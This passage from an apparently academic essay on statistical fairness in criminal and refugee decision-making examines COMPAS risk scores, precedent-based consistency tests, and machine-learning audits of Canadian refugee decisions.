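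Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that almost none of the group metrics is a necessary condition of fairness. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

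| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

No program could be expected to predict the coin flips better than Hedden's, and his ignores which room people are in. Nobody can complain of unfair treatment because of their room. But the program fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal, because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups survives his argument. The argument therefore counts against predictive parity, Northpointe's main defense, as well as against the error rates ProPublica cited.

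Hedden admits that rooms are not like races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there doesn't affect their coins. He replies that a single fair program that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that criterion. A response summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts this for automated systems in general but argues that Hedden's reasoning doesn't apply to most systems in use. On this view, some of the criteria might still be necessary for those systems.

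I find the logic of the coin example hard to fault, but it leaves out the question that usually divides people in court, which is what information a decision should rely on. Everyone agrees that the coin's label is the right thing to look at, but it is much less clear whether a parent's time in jail should count when deciding on a defendant's release. Hedden allows that a violated metric may be evidence that a program relies on something it shouldn't.

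In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) uses that idea to defend error rates. She argues that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5. Among white defendants there were 349 and 461, a ratio of about 0.8. These ratios raise the worry that the system errs toward detention for black defendants and toward release for white defendants. Hellman thinks an unequal ratio gives us reason to suspect unfairness, but is not itself unfair. Her claim is consistent with the coin example, where the ratios also differ but an investigation would find nothing wrong.

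Error rates also matter because of how courts use the scores. Chouldechova considers a policy under which everyone rated higher risk gets a longer penalty. If that penalty is 24 months longer, then by ProPublica's figures black defendants who would not reoffend serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend (24 times the gap of 21 percentage points). Equal precision does not prevent this disparity. The problem may lie in the policy rather than the score, since the same gap in error rates would affect defendants quite differently if those rated high risk received help instead of longer sentences.

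In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they haven't committed is controversial regardless of race, and a formula that defendants can't examine is hard to challenge. Narayanan treats fairness metrics as diagnostics at best.

### What the law asks of such tools

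The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that someone else was treated better from complaints that a person received less than they were due. ProPublica's finding supports a complaint of the first kind, but the best-known court case about COMPAS was mostly about what a defendant is due.

A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's high COMPAS score when sentencing him to prison in a case involving charges of driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing from police. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because he couldn't check its secret formula, it rested on data about groups rather than on him, and it took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consult one when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison,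 whether someone can safely live under supervision, or what conditions to set. Judges may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

The court also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges in writing that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders too high. The court accepted the use of sex in the scores because it improved accuracy. ProPublica's data give this some support. In Broward County, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high-risk.

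*Loomis* sets no limit on unequal error rates. It requires judges to have reasons independent of the score, which is closer to what a legal decision needs, but a judge who has seen a score may find it hard to set aside. ProPublica describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail, but after seeing Zilly's scores, the judge imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, saying he would likely have given that sentence without COMPAS.

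*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searches American constitutional law, statutes and regulations for the kinds of fairness that computer scientists discuss. It finds that policies often adopt procedural and group fairness but ignore individual fairness. Procedural fairness here means rules about which facts a tool may use, which is much narrower than due process. Pennsylvania's regulations, for example, list age, sex and prior convictions among the permitted risk factors. Some policies contradict one another about which demographic facts are acceptable.

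The neglect of individual fairness is odd, because the Supreme Court has long described equal protection in those terms. In 1920 it said the Constitution requires the government to treat people in similar circumstances alike. The Court was more guarded about group disparities, ruling in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law's disproportionate impact on one race is relevant but does not by itself establish unconstitutional discrimination. One likely reason for the neglect is that individual fairness requires someone to decide what makes defendants similar, whereas a regulation can easily list permitted facts or require a comparison of rates.

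The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the systems so that they are appropriately accurate and people can oversee them. The Act does not specify whether systems should satisfy equalized odds or predictive parity, or set a threshold for either.

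These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for this category of high-risk systems. When a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects someone, a separate provision of the Act entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

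## Testing COMPAS scores for consistency with earlier cases

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute compared groups, so neither could say whether the program had scored a particular defendant consistently with the others. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal argument, can check this by treating each score as a precedent and looking for other scores that contradict it.

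### How one case binds another

Courts often have no clear rule to apply and have to weigh factors, which *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) describes as tentative reasons for or against a conclusion. Once a court has weighed them in one case, its decision becomes a precedent for others.

Factors go back to HYPO, a 1980s program that argued trade secret cases. Trade secrets are hard to define exactly, so HYPO represented each case by facts that help or hurt the party claiming to have one, such as how far outsiders knew the information and how much the owner had spent developing it. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), explains that HYPO argued in three steps: one side cites a similar past case, the other points out differences, and the first side answers.

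The philosopher John Horty later worked out when a past case determines how a court must decide a new one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example. A plaintiff who had taken security measures to protect a secret won, even though the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders and the product could be reverse-engineered. In a later case, the plaintiff had also taken security measures and the product could also be reverse-engineered, but this plaintiff had told nobody, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit. The second plaintiff had everything in their favor that the first did, plus the defendant's deceit, and had less against them. If the first plaintiff deserved to win, the second does a fortiori, or with even stronger reason.

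Horty's version of the a fortiori constraint makes this general. Let F be the set of factors that favored the winner of the past case, and A the set of factors against. F′ and A′ are the factors for and against the same side in a new case. That side must win again if

F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A

In words, the new case has at least the same factors in favor and no additional factors against.

A court can avoid following a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means pointing to a difference that makes the new case weaker. If the later plaintiff had taken no security measures, F would no longer be contained in F′, and the court could decide either way. Deceit by the defendant is also a difference, but it strengthens the plaintiff's claim, so the court can't use it to rule for the defendant.

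In the example, the later court still ruled for the defendant. A set of decided cases, or *case base*, is *inconsistent* if the constraint requires the opposite outcome for at least one of its cases. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) shows that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier (a program that sorts cases into outcomes) could satisfy the constraint everywhere and still reproduce every past decision. An inconsistency therefore proves that no program satisfying the constraint produced those decisions from those factors alone.

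Horty calls this account the result model. For common law courts, he prefers the reason model, which also considers the reason a court gave for its decision. Tests on datasets use the result model because training data contain facts and outcomes but no reasons. These tests can therefore show that two decisions are inconsistent, but not whether either has a good rationale.

### Three defendants and a range of scores

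Many facts come in degrees. Horty extended the account to these by ranking their values, and van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, apply a version in which the outcome can also be a number. Their example has three defendants:

| | Age | Prior offenses | Sex | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 30 | 1 | Female | 5 |
| Second defendant | 20 | 4 | Male | 8 |
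| Third defendant | 25 | 2 | Female | ? |

The researchers assume that being younger, having more prior offenses and being male each raise the risk. The third defendant is younger than the first and has more prior offenses, so her score must be at least the first defendant's 5. The second defendant is younger than the third, has more prior offenses and is male, so her score must be no higher than his 8. Any score from 5 to 8 is consistent with these two cases.

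To run this test, the auditor only has to choose the facts and say, for each one, which direction raises the score. The test doesn't require a numerical measure of how similar two people are. It also doesn't use data on who reoffended, so unequal arrest rates can't distort it the way they distort error rates.

### Almost no consistent risk scores

Van Woerkom and colleagues ran the test on 11,671 records from Broward County. They used five facts: age at assessment, age at first arrest, sex, number of prior offenses, and whether the defendant had a partner. COMPAS first produces a raw score, such as 0.11, which has no unit and can be negative. The raw score then becomes a decile from 1 to 10, which shows where the defendant ranks against a *norm group*, a sample meant to represent the population. The deciles in turn give the low, medium and high bands. Consistency here means the share of records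 that don't conflict with any other record. With the researchers' own choice of direction for each fact, the results were:

| Risk score | Raw | Decile | Low/medium/high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| General recidivism | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Violent recidivism | 0% | 2% | 7% |

The figures rise slightly from left to right because coarser scores can conflict in fewer cases. For example, decile scores of 5 and 6 can contradict each other, but both count as medium. Two statistical methods of choosing the directions also gave low figures, none above 14%.

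A consistency of 0% does not mean that every score was wrong. Suppose 99 defendants with identical records score 5 and one more with the same record scores 6. Each of the 100 scores conflicts with at least one other, so consistency is 0%, although changing the 6 to a 5 would make it 100%.

Van Woerkom and colleagues think the most likely cause of the low figures is that ProPublica never received many of COMPAS's inputs, rather than a fault in COMPAS itself. Suppose the third defendant in the example had scored 4. Her score would seem to conflict with that of the first defendant, who is older, has fewer prior offenses and scored 5. But COMPAS also uses a drug-problem scale, which the dataset doesn't contain. If the first defendant scored 8 on that scale and the third only 4, the first would be riskier in one respect, and the scores would no longer conflict.

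They have another reason to suspect the data. The developers of COMPAS have said that its risk scales are based on regression models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Van Woerkom proves that the scores from a large class of such models are always 100% consistent if the auditor has all the inputs and knows whether each one raises or lowers the score. If one defendant is at least as risky as another on every input, every term in the sum is at least as large, and so is the total. Converting the total into a probability doesn't change the order. Van Woerkom fitted a small model of this kind to Broward County data:

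total = −0.04 − 0.2 × married − 0.03 × age + 0.11 × priors + 0.55 × male

"Married" and "male" are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "priors" counts recent offenses. If the three defendants are unmarried and all their offenses are recent, the totals are −0.83 for the 30-year-old woman, −0.57 for the 25-year-old woman and 0.35 for the man. These totals convert to 30%, 36% and 59% chances of reoffending. The 25-year-old woman's chance is between the other two, as the constraint requires.

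The missing-inputs explanation is plausible, but a later test gave it little support. Other researchers had added probation records to ProPublica's data, supplying some of the missing inputs. When Van Woerkom repeated the analysis on this fuller dataset, the raw scores were still 0% consistent. The drug-problem scale was still missing, so the explanation may yet be right.

The inconsistency may have other causes. The researchers who added the probation records argued that COMPAS scores do not depend linearly on age, which the company disputed. A nonlinear relationship would cause inconsistency only if the score rose with age over some range. The same researchers found many defendants with long records and low scores, and van Woerkom suspects that such outliers explain much of the inconsistency. Nobody can settle the question without the complete inputs, which the company has not released.

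The result of a consistency test therefore depends on which facts are recorded. Leaving out a fact that the program used can only lower the measured consistency, because it removes a possible ground for distinguishing two people, while adding facts can only raise it, even if they are irrelevant. If an auditor recorded enough details about each defendant, almost nobody would be at least as risky as anybody else in every respect, and the scores would pass because there would be almost no pairs of defendants left to compare.

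### Supervision levels and the conversion to deciles

COMPAS also recommends how closely officials should supervise a defendant, on a scale from 1 to 4. This recommendation depends mainly on the risk scores, which are in the dataset, so missing inputs are much less of a problem. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that the levels were 84% consistent when they used the raw risk scores as inputs, 100% with the deciles and 72% with the bands. The 100% result is substantial because three scores with ten values each allow only 1,000 combinations, and there were about 12,000 records, so there were many defendants to compare. However, the result depends on the chosen directions, and consistency with the deciles fell to 22% when a regression chose them.

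This test treats the risk scores as a step between the basic facts and the recommendation. Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, has criticized models of precedent with intermediate steps because different facts can establish the same intermediate conclusion more or less strongly. Prakken and van Woerkom answer this criticism in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025). The criticism has less force for COMPAS anyway, because the intermediate conclusions are scores, which record differences of degree.

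The rise from 84% to 100% should have been impossible. Grouping the inputs into deciles erases small differences between defendants, so more of them become comparable and more conflicts can appear. Consistency can therefore only stay the same or fall, as it did with the bands.

The researchers traced the problem to pairs such as two men whose raw general recidivism scores of 0.14 and 0.11 appeared in the data as deciles 7 and 8, respectively. The second man had lower raw scores on all three scales, but COMPAS recommended level 4 for him and level 3 for the first man. These recommendations conflict when the men are compared by raw score but not by decile, because the deciles make the second man's recidivism risk look higher. By the same a fortiori test, the conversion of raw scores to deciles was 100% consistent for violent recidivism but only 47% for failure to appear and 23% for general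 recidivism.

In 2024 the researchers described this as an error in the dataset and could only speculate about its cause. Van Woerkom now attributes it to the use of several norm groups. The company doesn't publish these groups, so van Woerkom reconstructed them by sorting the assessments into as few groups as possible, keeping any two assessments whose conversions contradict each other in separate groups. The general recidivism and failure-to-appear scores each needed three groups, and the violent recidivism scores needed one. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, which suggests separate norms for men, but that can't be the whole explanation because both people in the pair above were men.

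Under van Woerkom's reconstructed boundaries, a raw general recidivism score of −0.5 is in decile 6 for one norm group, 5 for another and 4 for the third. Deciles 5 and 6 count as medium risk, and decile 4 counts as low. If the reconstruction is right, two defendants with the same raw score could fall on opposite sides of the line ProPublica used to define "higher risk". This bears on Northpointe's defense of COMPAS against ProPublica, which relied partly on the argument that a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. Van Woerkom recommends comparing deciles only within a norm group, which many studies of the data, including ProPublica's, did not do.

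The 100% figure also has a simple explanation. A manual for the version of COMPAS used in New York describes how the program calculates supervision levels, and the results of that calculation match the levels in the Broward County data. If the program calculates the levels from the deciles, the two should be consistent.

### Where the constraint does not fit

Two months before their study of COMPAS scores, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested a different column of the data in the journal article *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*. The outcome was whether each of 5,873 people had actually reoffended within two years. Only 8% of these cases were consistent.

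A few unusual people caused most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offenses who did not reoffend. If his case were a precedent, nobody whose characteristics pointed less strongly to reoffending could reoffend, but 1,765 such people did. A 49-year-old woman with no prior offenses did reoffend, which contradicts the outcomes of 2,296 people who didn't. These contradictions aren't unfair, because people don't follow precedent when deciding whether to commit a crime. Consistency rose to 100% when only age and prior offenses were kept and the outcomes were replaced with the predictions of a short rule. The rule predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses.

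A decision maker can also fail the test while applying the law perfectly. In a fictional welfare benefit that the researchers examined, a patient's spouse can claim travel costs for hospital visits. The spouse must live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, and beyond that distance if the patient is an outpatient. Living farther away therefore helps some claimants and hurts others, but the model allows only one direction for everyone. When a regression chose the directions, cases that followed the benefit rules without error were only 48.5% consistent. After the researchers removed the distance condition and the other facts without a fixed direction, and relabeled the cases to match, consistency was 100%.

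Statistical methods can also treat a fact as raising or lowering risk when it should do neither. The original COMPAS data include race, which van Woerkom and colleagues left out of their test but used to compare ways of ranking values by risk. Ranking by correlation with reoffending put white defendants lowest and Asian defendants a little over halfway up. Ranking by the share who reoffended put Asian defendants lowest, at 28%, and white defendants a little over halfway up, at 40%. Only 0.4% of the defendants were Asian, which pulled their correlation toward zero. A judge could not use either ranking as a reason for a decision, even though a computer could run the test with either one.

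Van Woerkom proposes the constraint as a concrete definition of fairness for automated decisions. It seems more useful as a check, because Fleisher's charge of circularity applies here too. A regression that added points for being black would be 100% consistent if the auditor ranked race the way the program did.

### Precedents that conflict

Horty's models assume that the past cases are already consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, consider this unrealistic for actual courts. The two trade secret cases, for example, would conflict if a third plaintiff took security measures but disclosed the secret, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the defendant used deceit. The first case would require a ruling for the plaintiff, and the second would require one for the defendant.

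Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding the court and date of each decision, using England and Wales as their model. Higher courts bind lower ones, and the County Courts, at the bottom, bind no other court. If the Supreme Court decided the first case and the Court of Appeal later decided the second in ignorance of that binding precedent, the second decision was *per incuriam* and has no authority, so the third plaintiff should win. If the Supreme Court also decided the second case, with a larger panel so that it could depart from its earlier ruling, it overruled the first case and the defendant should win. Two decisions from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, since neither court could have read the other's reasons.

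This work is still theoretical, but it matters for anyone who tests court decisions for consistency. Without the court and date of each case, they cannot tell whether a supreme court lawfully departed from precedent or decided arbitrarily. COMPAS scores have no such hierarchy, and one defendant's score cannot overrule another's.

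## Canadian refugee decisions examined by three methods

A tribunal writes down its reasons, unlike COMPAS, which produces only a score, so a computer can process the tribunal's decisions directly. Barale and colleagues tested whether machine learning could evaluate the fairness of refugee decisions using AsyLex, a collection of 59,112 documents from Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board dated 1996 to 2022. They applied three common methods, which often gave conflicting results, and concluded that none could separate unjust disparities from lawful differences. That seems right for those methods, but part of the conflict comes from flaws in the data and the tests, and other statistical designs can establish more.

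### When group membership is a reason for protection

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol, refugees are people with a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Sexual orientation can count as membership of a particular social group. *Claim Types in Canada's Refugee Determination System* (Rehaag, 2024) describes how Canada decides who qualifies. The Refugee Protection Division of the Immigration and Refugee Board decides the claim. Most people it refuses can appeal to the Board's Refugee Appeal Division. They can also ask the Federal Court to review a refusal, but they first need the court's permission, called leave.

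Demographic parity fits this system badly. Suppose a government jails members of a religious minority. Of 100 claimants from the minority, 70 have a well-founded fear, and of 100 claimants from the majority religion, 20 do. An official who decides every case correctly will have grant rates of 70% and 20%. To equalize them, the official would have to refuse genuine refugees or protect people who don't qualify. Another common check for discrimination is to change only the claimant's religion and see whether the decision changes. In many refugee cases it should change, because the claimant's religion is the reason for the persecution.

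Parity makes more sense for facts the Convention doesn't mention, such as the city of the hearing or the person who decides the case. A hearing's location can't justify a refusal. A gap between cities may still have a lawful explanation, though, since claimants from different countries may settle in different places.

### Three methods and their results

Feature analysis compares grant rates across recorded facts. The Board rejected 72.9% of the cases, but grant rates for its individual members, whom the study calls judges, ranged from 0% to 100%. The grant rate was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012, and Ottawa's rate was 28.4 percentage points lower than Winnipeg's. Women received protection in 20% of cases, minors in 16.4% and LGBTQIA+ claimants in 12.2%, compared with an average that the study gives here as 26.3%.

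Some of the extremes come from small numbers. A judge with one recorded case can only have a grant rate of 0% or 100%, and none of the twenty busiest judges in the study's chart granted more than about 45% of cases. *AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the collection, reports only 183 documents from 2000, and its figures imply that only about 135 documents record a hearing in Winnipeg. Busy judges still differ widely. One rejected all 161 of their cases in the chart, and another granted 40 of 88.

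For the clustering method, Barale and colleagues used an OpenAI program to turn the full text of each decision into an embedding, so that decisions with similar wording were close together. They then divided the decisions into two clusters using K-means, which places a center for each cluster, assigns every text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Grants made up 7.2% of the decisions in one cluster and 40.6% in the other, which contained 89.3% of all the grants in the collection. But the clusters did not differ significantly by year, city or gender, or in how many claimants were minors or LGBTQIA+.

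Two decisions can share almost every word even when one finds that the police would protect the claimant and the other finds they would not, so the two may end up in the same cluster. Barale and colleagues add that the important reasoning usually comes in the last few paragraphs, so the rest of the text dominates the comparison. Decisions in the cluster with few grants tended to emphasize credibility, while those in the other cluster referred more often to family ties and vulnerability. The researchers think this reflects how the Board writes, since refusals often rest on a lack of credibility and use uniform language, whereas grants have more varied reasons.

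For prediction, the researchers trained two kinds of model to guess the outcome. A random forest used recorded facts. It combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the hearing took place before 2010. A simple neural network used the full text of the decisions. The researchers then calculated how much each kind of fact contributed to the random forest's predictions:

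| Kind of fact | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Context, such as the judge, dates and city | 0.37 |
| Legal citations, procedure and supporting evidence | 0.31 |
| Claimant's characteristics and country of origin | 0.15 |
| Legally salient facts: credibility, legal ground and explanations | 0.15 |

The hearing date was the most important single fact. Barale and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned institutional patterns instead of legal reasoning.

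### Why the results conflict

Their summary of which disparities each method detected shows how often the methods disagreed:

| Disparity across | Feature analysis | Clustering | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cities | Yes | No | No |
| Claimant groups | Yes | Country only | No |
| Judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even this table doesn't fully match the rest of the study, where Barale and colleagues call prediction inconclusive on legal grounds and rank the judge's identity as a better predictor than legal explanations.

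The disagreement about judges arises because even a very large difference between them does not affect a program's accuracy if it never changes the best guess about the outcome. The researchers built a controlled subset of 592 decisions by six judges. Three of them never granted protection, and the others granted it in 42%, 44% and 45% of their cases. Since all six rejected more than half of their cases, the best guess is always rejection. A program given only the judge's identity would therefore get 427 of the 592 cases right, or 72.1%, the same as a program given no information.

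The difference does appear in another of the study's measures, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen grant a higher score than a randomly chosen refusal, so guessing would score 50%. With only the judge's identity, the random forest scored 75% on the controlled subset and 67.6% on the complete collection. Both scores are above 50%, so the judge's identity carries information about the outcome in these data.

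The controlled subset has a more basic problem. The researchers chose the six judges for their different grant rates, then tested whether the rates differed, so the result was bound to be highly significant. They also found that LGBTQIA+ claimants' grant rate was 54 percentage points higher before the more generous judges, and that minors' was 20 points higher. Some increase was inevitable because the other three judges had granted nothing to anyone. The more useful finding is that the judges who never granted protection heard a disproportionate share of the cases brought by women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants. Barale and colleagues infer from this that the Board doesn't assign cases at random.

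The researchers found no significant difference between years in how the decisions clustered, although the grant rate was sixteen times as high in 2012 as in 2000. This result is harder to explain, because if one cluster contains nearly all the grants, years with many grants should be overrepresented in it. With only two clusters, K-means may have separated the decisions by the most common difference in wording and captured no others.

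Feature analysis compares how often people received protection, clustering compares wording, and prediction tests which facts help guess an outcome. A fact can matter for one of these purposes and not for another, so a conflict between the methods doesn't show that statistics can't measure fairness.

### A low grant rate and a high recall

Barale and colleagues tested their models for equal opportunity by comparing recall, the share of people granted protection whom the model also predicts will get it. They chose this metric because it fits legal principles and focuses on the favorable outcome. The table compares the random forest's results with the Board's grant rates. The column for always rejecting assumes that the test cases had the same grant rates as the collection.

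| Claimants | Board's grant rate | Model's recall | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ | 12.2% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| Minors | 16.4% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 83.6% |
| Women | 20.0% | 80.8% | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| All | 26.3% | 82.7% | 79.1% | 73.7% |

LGBTQIA+ claimants have the lowest grant rate and the highest recall. Both figures can be correct because the grant rate describes the Board's decisions, while recall is the share of the Board's grants that the model correctly identifies. An auditor who looked only at grant rates would suspect that the Board treated these claimants worse than others, and one who looked only at recall would think that the model favored them. Out of 1,000 LGBTQIA+ claimants, the Board would grant protection to 122, and the model would correctly identify about 115 of them. Recall excludes the 878 who were refused, so if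 the Board had wrongly refused 100 of them, the model could repeat all 100 mistakes without lowering its recall.

The gap in recall between men and women also depends on the model. The random forest's recall was 86.1% for men and 80.8% for women, but the neural network's was 97.8% for men and 99.8% for women. The Board's decisions were the same in both tests, so the reversal is not evidence of how the Board treats women.

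### How much the models learned

Using all the facts, the random forest predicted 79.1% of cases correctly, only about six percentage points better than always predicting rejection, which would be right in about 73%. With only one kind of fact, it did almost no better than that baseline: its accuracy was 73.2% with the judge's identity, 73.0% with information about the claimant, and 74.1% with the legal explanations. These differences are too small to support strong claims about which kind of fact drives the decisions.

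The study reports an accuracy of "up to 93.8%", but that figure is the macro F1 score on the controlled subset, where accuracy was 77.0%. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the scores for grants and rejections. If t is the share of all cases that are correctly predicted grants, n the share that are correctly predicted rejections, and e the share that are errors, the two F1 scores are 2t/(2t+e) and 2n/(2n+e). Their average can't exceed t+n, which is the accuracy, so a macro F1 of 93.8% and an accuracy of 77.0% can't describe the same predictions. The F1 scores may come from an earlier stage of training with rebalanced data, but the researchers don't explain the difference. They also describe rejections as the smaller class, which they duplicated to balance the data, although rejections were by far the larger class.

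The neural network's accuracy was much higher, at 94.9%, but its input was the full decision, which often states the outcome. According to the *Dataset Card for AsyLex*, one file consists of sentences that should directly give the result, such as "appeal is dismissed". In the AsyLex paper, Barale and colleagues report that a language model could classify such sentences as grants or refusals with 99.34% accuracy, and they used a classifier of this kind to produce most of the outcome labels. A network trained on the full text could therefore score very well by finding the sentence that had supplied the label.

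In a more realistic test of prediction from the same paper, the researchers gave language models only the dates, places and similar details from the first page of each document. The best model was right in 74.79% of cases, compared with 72.36% for always predicting rejection.

### Whether the law really counted for so little

The study's most striking evidence that the model ignored the law is the gap in importance scores between context (0.37) and legally salient facts (0.15). That gap depends heavily on how the researchers measured importance and sorted the facts.

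The importance scores are based on Gini impurity. If a share p of the cases in a group are grants, the group's impurity is 2p(1−p), which is 0.5 when half are grants and zero when all the outcomes are the same. Each time a tree uses a fact to divide a group, the fall in impurity adds to that fact's importance. This favors facts with many different values. Suppose ten cases have ten different hearing dates. A tree can divide them at nine points, and the best of the nine will usually seem useful by luck, even if dates have nothing to do with outcomes. A fact with two values, such as whether the hearing was by video, allows only one division. Dates and judges both have many values, so their importance may be exaggerated. A better test would shuffle the dates among cases the model hasn't seen and measure how much its accuracy falls.

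The groups also differ in size, since the researchers list eight kinds of contextual facts but only three kinds of legally salient ones. The average per kind is slightly higher for the legally salient facts, at 0.050 against 0.046 for the contextual ones.

Some facts outside the "legally salient" group are clearly relevant to the law. Supporting evidence is grouped with citations and procedure, and country of origin with the claimant's characteristics, although a refugee claim depends on conditions in a particular country. Even the date can be legally relevant. If war breaks out in March, a claimant with a hearing in April may have a well-founded fear that did not exist in February. The model can't separate this effect from a change in the Board's attitude, and neither can an auditor who sees only an importance score.

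Barale and colleagues report that the program that picked facts out of the text had an F1 score of 50 for legal grounds, the lowest for any kind of fact they tested. It scored 70 for explanations, 79 for credibility and 89 for dates. A fact that the program often misses or misreads will look less important than it was to the Board.

These problems don't show that the model understood refugee law. It did only slightly better than always predicting rejection, which suggests that it learned very little, so it is weak evidence about what influenced the Board.

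### Which decisions are in the collection

Published refugee decisions are an unrepresentative sample. Rehaag found that most claims in Canada succeed at first instance, but the Board published fewer than 5% of first-instance decisions even before it largely stopped publishing them in 2020. For much of the period, members usually did not write reasons when they granted protection, so the published decisions are mostly refusals. The Board published 11,977 of the 46,427 appeal decisions it made from 2013 to 2021, without explaining how it chose them. The 26.3% grant rate in AsyLex is therefore a poor guide to a claimant's chance of success.

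Barale and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative, but say they are comparing methods with one another, not estimating the Board's true rates. This is a reasonable defense of their main argument, because even a biased sample can show that the methods conflict. But it doesn't support their findings about particular groups.

AsyLex may also contain many documents that aren't refugee decisions. Barale and colleagues write that 92% of the cases come from the Refugee Appeal Division, but the AsyLex paper shows that this figure applies only to the 23,022 documents in which a program could identify the tribunal. It can't describe the whole collection, because the division opened only in December 2012 and about 45% of the documents date from 2012 or earlier. AsyLex has 3,686 documents from 2012, but Rehaag could find only 828 published first-instance refugee decisions for that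 year. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (Wallace and Rehaag, 2025) describes another public collection with about 14,000 refugee appeal decisions and 7,600 first-instance ones, far fewer than the 59,112 documents in AsyLex.

A likely explanation is that AsyLex includes decisions of the Board's Immigration Appeal Division, which deals with matters such as family sponsorship. One of the two sample records in the AsyLex paper comes from that division. If many other records do too, the average grant rate mixes refugee claims with cases decided under different legal rules. LGBTQIA+ claimants, whom the program would mostly find in refugee cases, could then appear to do badly only because refugee cases in the collection succeed less often than other cases.

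A newer study, Rehaag's *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), examined 28,852 published Canadian refugee decisions from the Board and the Federal Court and found the opposite pattern for these claimants. On appeal to the Board, people who had claimed within a year of first entering Canada won 36% of cases involving sexual orientation or gender identity and 25% of cases on grounds unrelated to gender or sexuality. People who claimed later won 27% and 19%, respectively. The study still covers only published decisions, but each comparison is between refugee claims at the same stage of the process.

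Rehaag also had better tools for extracting legal facts. He used a language model to extract the ground of the claim, its timing and its outcome from every decision. He then read 100 randomly chosen decisions and judged 292 of the model's 293 answers reasonable. The check was lenient, since Rehaag was the only reviewer, knew which findings were expected and accepted any defensible reading. But it suggests that poor extraction is a problem with AsyLex that newer studies can largely avoid.

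### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

A defender of statistics can answer Barale and colleagues by studying a court that assigns cases to its judges at random. Each judge who hears enough cases will receive roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a large difference in grant rates must come from the judges. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, an American research organization that analyzes government records, compares this to a drug trial. The researcher doesn't need to know which claims were good, or which facts made them good, because random assignment balances those facts between the judges.

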